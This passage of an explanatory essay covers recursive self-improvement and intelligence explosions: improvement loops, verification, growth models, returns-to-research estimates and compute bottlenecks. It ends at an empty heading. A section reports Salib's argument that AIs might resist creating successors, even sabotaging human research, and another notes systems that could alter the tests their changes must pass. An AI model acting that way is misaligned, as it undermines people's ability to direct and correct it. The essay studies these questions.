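AlphaEvolve changed the code that trains a model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the software around one. The philosopher Toby Ord lists these and several other targets for improvement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They differ enormously in how long one round takes:

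| Part | Example of an improvement | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| The harness, or scaffold: software that gives a model its tools and instructions | A better file editor | Seconds |
| The weights, another name for the model's parameters | Further training on a particular skill | Hours to weeks |
| Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | The same ability from less compute, or more ability from the same compute | Months |
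| Chip designs | A circuit that does the same job with fewer parts | One to three years |
| Chip manufacture | A successor to EUV lithography, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | Decades |

Ord gives the times for harnesses, pretraining and chip manufacture, and the other two times are rough estimates. "Seconds" is the time for a quick redesign without much testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about once every four hours, because each agent had to write its changes and then attempt up to 200 programming tasks.

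Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they improve only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at AI research. An agent can redesign its harness thousands of times, but eventually its tools will be excellent and the model using them will still be the same.

Hardware improvements can go much further, but they take longer to arrive. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. Google's engineers checked the change and put it into the design for an upcoming chip. The change could not speed up any training until Google had manufactured and installed the chip.

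A round also takes at least as long as its experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) modeled intelligence as the ability to choose good ideas to test. In this model, a system picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are good, it picks a good one with probability β + (1 − β)r.

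Suppose 1 idea in 20 is good. A system with β = 0.9 picks a good idea 90.5 percent of the time, and one with β = 0.1 does so 14.5 percent of the time. The first system needs about a sixth as many experiments, but each experiment takes just as long. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when each experiment took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took 1, although the two settings also differed in other ways. The model leaves out that a more intelligent system might design quicker experiments. Even so, there is usually a minimum time an experiment can take, and whether progress speeds up depends heavily on how short that minimum is.

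### What "itself" means

None of these loops is simply one thing improving itself, though people call them all self-improvement. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asked what the "self" is. He compared a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound circulates until it breaks down into noise. In his view, a loop needs something to generate a signal and something to change it. Many copies of a model with the same training do not provide enough variety.

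The phrase "an AI that improves itself" can refer to at least three different arrangements:

- A program edits its own files, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The "self" is the agent's code.
- A model designs and trains a successor, as in Good's original argument. No individual system improves. The "self" is more like a family, in which each child is more capable than its parent. Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that AI could not yet do this on its own.
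- A company's staff use AI to build the next model. What improves itself is the whole company, including its people, models and computers. Anthropic already works this way.

All three count as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, which Ord also uses. An intelligence explosion only requires that each round leave someone or something better equipped for the next. A series of models could far surpass human intelligence even if no model changed after its release.

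Salvaggio is right that the word "self" can cause confusion, because evidence about one kind of self-improvement may not apply to another. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its tools, which doesn't show that a model can train a better model. A company may work much faster with AI and still be unable to operate without its staff.

His comparison with a microphone applies best to a closed loop, but a company's loop is open because it takes in new data, experimental results, user complaints and staff ideas. A model that trained its own successor could also run experiments and learn from them. Whether a loop amplifies improvements or noise depends largely on how well the loop separates the two.

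### The checking problem

Without a way to distinguish good changes from bad ones, an improvement loop will either stop or go in the wrong direction. Even a test that is usually right may not be good enough. Suppose that 10 out of 100 proposed changes would help, and that each of the other 90 would do as much harm as a good change does good. A test that passes 90 percent of the good changes and 20 percent of the bad ones will let through 9 good changes and 18 bad ones, so the system gets worse. If the test passes only 2 percent of the bad changes, about 2 get through along with the 9 good ones, and the system improves.

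Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel that verification is "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems (Schlak 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). If an AI can't check whether what it has developed is any good, the loop may stop after the first round. Yang also pointed out that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

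Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, was more optimistic. He told the magazine that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining, and he gave a 50 percent chance of a self-improving AI within five years. Clune has a stake in the answer because he co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such an AI.

The evidence on models that check their own work without outside help mostly supports Yang. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review experiments in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers. The gains usually stop after a few attempts, and the answers often get worse. Training new models on the output of old ones can also cause model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data.

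Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to obtain a sufficiently complete description of itself, simulate how it works and use the simulation to plan changes. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain and use its own code, so such a system is possible in principle. Zhang and colleagues think current language models have only "quasi-introspection". A model may be able to monitor some of its own reasoning, but there is no evidence that it has full access to its own workings.

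This threshold is a hypothesis about systems that improve themselves without outside help, and it may not matter much for a company. Engineers don't fully understand how their models work either, yet they improve them by training and testing. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that no general method can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. But a practical loop only needs a test that is right often enough about the changes it tries.

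Results are easiest to check when there is a clear score. In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, the agents could see how much of the gap each attempt had closed. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents had no such score. The researchers gave them questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they did not change their approach when it was plainly failing.

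A score can also be misleading. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in error between a simple probe and the best possible one. But results on separate test data typically lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was trying to raise, and the researchers had to work out why before running it again.

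A system that can change its own improvement process might also alter the test its changes must pass. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised process may accept changes that the old one would have rejected, so people have to recheck any safety guarantees after each revision. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reduced this risk in the Darwin Gödel Machine by keeping the selection of agents outside the agents' control.

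AI can do some of the checking. At Anthropic, a version of Claude reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

An AI that could do all six steps might still have a reason not to, but the usual view is that it would go ahead, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

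Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replied that this works only if the smarter system keeps the same goal. Otherwise, the smarter system may compete with the AI that made it and win. Salib, a law professor, uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, so his argument doesn't depend on AI having feelings.

Salib argues that an AI can't simply copy its goal into its successor, because training often produces a different goal from the one the trainer intended. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. The researchers then put the AI in a place with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, as if keys were valuable in themselves.

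Suppose people train an AI to make paper clips, and it ends up with the goal of bending metal. It trains a successor using the same reward for making paper clips. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient than bending them, and ends up with the goal of casting metal. It makes more paper clips, but it takes metal that the first AI would have bent. The first AI could copy the reward, which is a piece of code, but it could not easily copy its own goal, which lies somewhere in billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

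Salib expects AI systems to recognize this danger before they can improve themselves, but to solve it only later. Recognizing the danger takes less skill than doing advanced AI research, and there are many more ways to build a capable successor than to build one with the right goal. Until an AI solved the problem, it would hold off on improving itself, so he predicts that progress will level off for a time at around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

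One objection is that many improvements don't change an AI's goals. An AI could get faster chips, run more copies of itself or write itself better tools, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Salib replies that copies might compete with each other if each copy's goal is about its own actions, and that a much faster AI might develop new priorities. Both are possible, but neither gives an AI much reason to avoid writing itself a better tool, such as a file editor.

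An AI might also decide the risk is worth taking. If its developers are going to replace it anyway, its choice may be between a successor it helped to shape and one it didn't. And even if 99 out of 100 AIs decline, the last one can still go ahead. Salib thinks, however, that AIs might cooperate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research to prevent a dangerous successor.

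If an AI found a way to pass on its goals, it would no longer have this reason to wait. The method would protect the AI's goals, which might not be the ones people wanted it to have. Researchers have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it cannot fully simulate, but the formal results so far concern idealized agents.

The biggest limitation of Salib's argument is that it applies only to an AI that decides for itself whether to improve. He sets aside AI systems that people use as tools, and he accepts that people might keep improving AI past the plateau. At a company, the staff decide whether to build the next model. Claude can speed up a training program at an engineer's request without having any goal that a successor would threaten.

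People also face the problem that Salib describes. Favaro and Clark warn that small flaws in the goals of today's models could grow as those models build their successors, until people lose control. They also suggest that models unable to solve the problem might be wise enough to stop development.

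## When repeated improvement speeds up and when it dies away

An improvement loop explodes if the gains from each round keep up with the growing difficulty of the next. An equation for the loop can show how strong the feedback has to be for this to happen.

### Three kinds of growth

Let A stand for how good an AI system is. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is easiest to think of A as algorithmic efficiency. The expression dA/dt means the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. If better AI makes research faster, this speed depends on A itself, and the usual equation is:

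dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the general pace, and r sets how strongly an improvement feeds back into further improvement.

When A doubles, the speed of progress rises by a factor of 2^r. But the next doubling also requires twice as much progress, since going from 2 to 4 adds twice as much as going from 1 to 2. If r = 1, the speed doubles too, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. This is exponential growth, as in a savings account with a fixed interest rate. If r = 0.5, the speed rises by only 41 percent, and each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before. If r = 1.5, the speed rises by 183 percent, and each doubling takes 29 percent less time.

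With A = 1 at the start and k = 1, the three cases look like this:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The last column follows the formula A = 1/(1 − t/2)². As t approaches 2, the part in brackets approaches zero and A grows without limit, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Any r above 1 eventually produces one. With r = 1.1, it comes at time 10. Economists call this kind of growth hyperbolic.

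Hyperbolic growth does occur for a while. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. But the growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects an AI's abilities to become infinite either. The usual view is that the equation might describe part of the growth, until a factor it leaves out becomes more important. The AI's abilities could still grow by many orders of magnitude before then.

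### Ideas that get harder to find

The equation doesn't explain why r should have one value rather than another. Most recent work takes an explanation from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each one is. The other two symbols stand for things that hold research back.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.6, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them solve the same problem or spend their time coordinating.

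The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". If β = 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 29 percent.

If the number of researchers is fixed, technology in this model grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to population growth, which better technology had made possible and which supplied more researchers.

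AI could supply more researchers much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed amount of compute, C. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, this is the equation from the beginning with an exponent of 1+λ−β. The exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which means the loop speeds up if the researchers gained from each improvement add more than the growing difficulty takes away.

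Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different numbers, so it is important to check which one they mean. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, uses it for the ratio λ/β. The threshold is 1 in both cases, but away from the threshold the numbers differ:

| λ | β | Exponent, 1+λ−β | Ratio, λ/β | Each doubling of A takes |
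|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 7 percent less time |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | The same time |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 11 percent more time |

A clearer name for the ratio λ/β is returns to research. It is the number of times A doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, and the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite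 after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers per doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time, and slows down if it grows by more.

A loop that is slowing down can still be fast. Forethought gives an example in which AI's efficiency first doubles a month after AI has taken over all the research. With returns of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the AI still becomes about 30 times more efficient in its first year. With returns of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If nothing interfered, efficiency would become infinite in less than three months.

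The weakest part of the model is L = CA, which treats better AI as just more AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this oddly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may still be useful as a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that helped more.

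### Infinity in four years

Computer scientists had written down equations for an intelligence explosion well before economists took an interest. Ord describes a simple example from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Solomonoff started from a version of Moore's law in which computers double in speed every two years. Suppose AI takes over the research behind this doubling. After the first doubling, the AI runs on computers that are twice as fast, so it can do the next two years of work in one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4), so computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

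The tenth doubling in this series takes about a day and a half. Nobody could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time, however fast they could think. Keeping Moore's law going has also required more and more researchers and money.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speeds do not have to double. Suppose the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on of the original time, and infinitely many rounds take only about 1.64 times as long as the first. But if the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their total grows without limit, though very slowly. If the first round takes a year, it takes 12,367 rounds to reach ten years.

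### Each round takes time

The continuous equations assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. Ord argued in August 2026 that this hides the important fact that real improvements come in rounds. A company has to finish training a model before using it to help build the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

Take the earlier case with r = 1.5, which reached infinity at time 2, and suppose that each round lasts 0.5. During the first round, A rises at its starting speed of 1, so it reaches 1.5. The new speed is 1.5^1.5, or about 1.84, and half a unit of time at that speed brings A to 2.4. Two more rounds bring it to 4.3 and then to 8.8:

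| Time | Continuous | Rounds of 0.25 | Rounds of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | Infinite | 17.8 | 8.8 |

Shorter rounds make A higher at time 2, but if every round has the same length, A stays finite, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth is still faster than any exponential. With rounds of 0.5, A is about 72 at time 3 and about 4,100 at time 4.

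A singularity is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord proves that one occurs if, and only if, the loop meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Solomonoff's series does this. The name refers to the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
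- **The boundlessness condition:** A would pass every finite level if the rounds went on forever.

Doing very well on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is a singularity even if the round adds only 1/n to A.

Forethought considered AI systems that speed up their own training, so that each generation takes less time to produce than the last. Ord accepts that this could continue for a while but thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. One reason to agree with him is that experiments take a minimum amount of time. In Luuk's model, even a system that always picks the best idea makes discoveries at most ten times as fast as one that picks it 10 percent of the time, no matter how rare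 good ideas are.

Other recent work includes the delay. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a gain in ability helps research only after it has gone through the whole development process, and part of it may be lost on the way. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next arrive sooner. It adds that checking improvements could take more and more resources, which could slow the loop.

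### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Even a continuous model can grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity. Ord's example is:

dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at about 2.7, it is about 15 at time 1, about 1,600 at time 2 and about 530 million at time 3. It stays finite at every later time. This equation might apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each learned a little from the others, so that individual productivity rose with the logarithm of their number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

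In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite needs rather special conditions. Slightly more feedback produces a singularity, and slightly less produces exponential growth or something slower. But when rounds of improvement have a minimum length, strong feedback normally produces faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite, and Ord considers this the default.

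This makes a literal singularity less likely, but it is not very reassuring. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, and people would then have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### How an explosion would end

If generation times have a minimum, an explosion could pass through several phases. Ord finds the following sequence quite plausible:

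1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises, and A grows faster than exponentially.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. A grows exponentially again, but at a much higher rate.
4. A gets close to some ceiling and levels off.

A could grow much faster at the machine pace than at the human pace. If each round improves A by 10 percent, two rounds a year increase it by 21 percent, while one round a week multiplies it by about 142 in a year.

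This sequence assumes that each round improves A by the same percentage. If each round instead added the same amount, growth would become linear once the rounds could not get any shorter.

The last phase depends on where the ceiling is. Ord lists six possibilities:

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, and some things are too chaotic to predict |
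| Available resources | The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and the others are a long way off |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the compute |
| Training data | Existing data contains little about some skills, especially those that are hard to put into words |
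| The starting system | The first AI may have limitations that stop progress before any of the other ceilings |

An intelligence explosion might stop at the best neural network that can run on existing types of chips, rather than at the limits of intelligence itself. That network could be much less capable than the nearly omniscient system people often imagine. Two explosions that started from different systems might also end at different levels of capability.

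A ceiling would be hard to see in advance. The standard way to include one is to subtract a second term from the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Growth stops when A reaches K. But when A is 1 percent of K, the second term slows growth by 1 percent, and no measurement of AI progress is anywhere near accurate enough to detect that.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Whether progress is speeding up can depend on how you measure it. The strength of chess programs, for example, is usually given as an Elo rating, and on this scale they have improved roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore multiplies its odds by about 1.8 a year, which is exponential growth. Ord argues that it is unclear which description is better, and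 that general measures of AI ability have the same problem.

Whether there is a singularity depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm, so people who disagree about which to use will still agree about whether there is one.

But some measures can become infinite without any dramatic change. Suppose you measure an AI by how long it works, on average, before it makes a mistake. If it stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, while the percentage of tasks it gets right only reaches 100. Similarly, the first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that this came from the choice of coordinates.

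Ord has the same worry about the time horizon, a popular measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's collection at any length, but it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

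### Estimates of returns to research

Researchers estimate returns to research by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, the returns are 2.

For the economy as a whole, the returns seem to be low. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, puts them at about 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. The returns seem to be higher in software. A 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, summarized by Epoch AI, estimated them in five areas of software. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how many Elo points each change adds and how many tests they run. The researchers converted the Elo points into the extra computing time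 that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests. They estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be a little above 1.

In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two types of mathematical problem-solving software, the central estimates were all above 1. But the researchers had only one average growth rate for each, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, so they gave more weight to chess. It's not clear that they should have, since improving a chess program may not be much like improving a language model.

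Forethought compared the growth in the number of researchers with the rate of progress in several areas of AI. The training compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 months in the board game Go and every 25 days in the video game *Dota*. For language models it halved about every 8 months, but that excludes improvements made after the main training run. The price of running a model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months and that the returns are between 1 and 4.

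The newest estimate, by Tadepalli in October 2026, separates capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks). Software progress can keep accelerating on fixed compute only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. Tom Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish capability from efficiency in their 2026 calibration.

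Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth into a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli used the growth of METR's time horizons and got returns of 3.45. Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck. But the 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either could be too low.

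Tadepalli also collected other estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and two by Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Area | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
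| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several areas of AI | Forethought | | 1–4 |

Most of the estimates for AI are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1, and the estimates share many weaknesses. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

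Better data on efficiency might not settle the question on its own. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them would make an explosion look more likely. But it suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that work best at large scale, or from better training data. An AI company with a fixed supply of chips might not be able to repeat such gains. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that the existing data is weak and the models may be wrong, and recommends targeted experiments instead of more estimates from past trends.

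No such estimate can show for certain whether growth will end in a singularity, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Ord points out that returns above 1 over a few years are evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but neither is proof. Even a rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a singularity. If A grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, A would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times as well.

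### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence on growth counts heavily against an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he considers the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. For that to happen, growth would have to be very fast and stay fast for a long time. Thorstad argues that this is an extraordinary claim and that the short arguments of Good, Chalmers and others provide far too little evidence for it.

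One reason to expect repeated improvement to slow down is that ideas get harder to find. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement will take more research effort than the last.

The usual reply is that this is true but not enough. The equations already include rising difficulty as β, and the loop can still speed up if the supply of researchers rises faster. Moore's law is an example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so it doubled roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. The number of transistors therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. If chips had been doing the research, and twice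 as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have sped up.

Those are big assumptions, and Thorstad has a separate argument against the second. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement in areas such as chess and Go. If intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing power, even exponential growth in hardware will produce only steady gains in intelligence.

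This argument is weaker than it looks, because the improvement in chess is linear only on the Elo scale. But changing the scale doesn't fully answer it. The loop depends on how much more research an AI can do when its effective compute doubles. If it can do twice as much, because it can run twice as many copies, then the logarithm doesn't matter. If progress depends on insights that no number of copies would have, Thorstad's worry is serious.

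Chalmers anticipated the objection about diminishing returns. He suggested that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what someone designs. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who was not much more intelligent than other people but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad seems right to reply that an example like this gives little evidence about whether growth would continue through many rounds. Turing also worked at the beginning of computer science, when many easy discoveries remained.

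The same point about duration applies to the estimates of returns. They come from a period when AI companies were hiring rapidly and buying far more chips every year, and returns could fall once the easier improvements are gone. Forethought accepts that returns must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of the hardware it runs on, but thinks there could be a great deal of progress first. Thorstad's argument gives good reason to doubt that an explosion is inevitable, but it doesn't show that returns are below 1 now or how soon they would fall below it.

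Thorstad also argues that growth runs into bottlenecks, much as Amdahl's law implies. In AI research, the most important possible bottleneck is the compute needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that an explosion can happen on fixed compute only if additional research labor can make up for the shortage of compute.

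## Whether software can improve fast on a fixed supply of chips

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software-only intelligence explosion, though he thinks such an explosion is plausible.

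Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a day, or one each. If it adds AI researchers until there are a million, an equal share would be one experiment every 27 years. In practice, they would spend the time choosing the 100 experiments most worth running each day, checking the code for bugs and getting more out of the results. But once they had made every experiment as useful as possible, only more chips would let them go faster. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further improvement would take more experiments, and progress would slow down.

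AIs that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the supply of chips is fixed, this leaves fewer for other uses, such as experiments. Better algorithms would eventually free some of the chips that run AI researchers, but the gain for experiments is limited. If half the chips run AI researchers and half run experiments, moving every chip to experiments only doubles the compute for experiments.

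### How far thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, and a company trying to keep its costs down responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, then σ is 2. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, like gas and electric heating, and complements when it is below 1, like cars and drivers.

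The usual formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute, L is research labor (human and AI), and F is the research effort they produce together. The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labor. When σ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit as σ approaches 1, F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

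With equal weights (γ = ½) and K = L = 1, research effort F is 1. If labor then grows a million-fold while compute stays fixed, the increase in F depends on σ. When σ = 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and F rises to 1/(½ + ½/1,000,000), or just under 2, because the labor term almost vanishes and the compute term doesn't change. When σ = 2, the exponent is ½, and F rises to (½ + ½ × 1,000)², or about 250,000.

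| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labor | With a million times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |

The limits also depend on the weights. If σ = 0.5 but compute has a weight of only 0.1, research effort can rise 10-fold instead of doubling.

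### What an explosion requires

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu put this formula into the standard model of research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed that AI can replace human researchers completely and that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. They then worked out when software progress would explode with all the chips held fixed. Here λ again allows for duplicated effort, and β for ideas getting harder to find:

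| σ | Condition for an explosion | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β | With equal weights, returns to research must be above 2 |
| Above 1 | λ > β | Returns to research must be above 1 |

If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers eventually stops increasing research effort. Growth could then keep speeding up only if each discovery made the next one easier. But in that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

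If σ is exactly 1, research effort has no limit, but each doubling of labor less than doubles it, so the condition is much harder to meet. Most central estimates of returns to research for AI software are between 1 and 2, which would meet the condition if σ were above 1 but not if σ were 1 and the weights were equal. This comparison is rough because researchers have measured effort in several different ways.

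Research effort can still increase greatly when σ is below 1. In the table, it can rise at most 32-fold at σ = 0.83. If the pace of progress rose as much, AI companies could do a decade's work in about four months, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

### Two estimates from the same data

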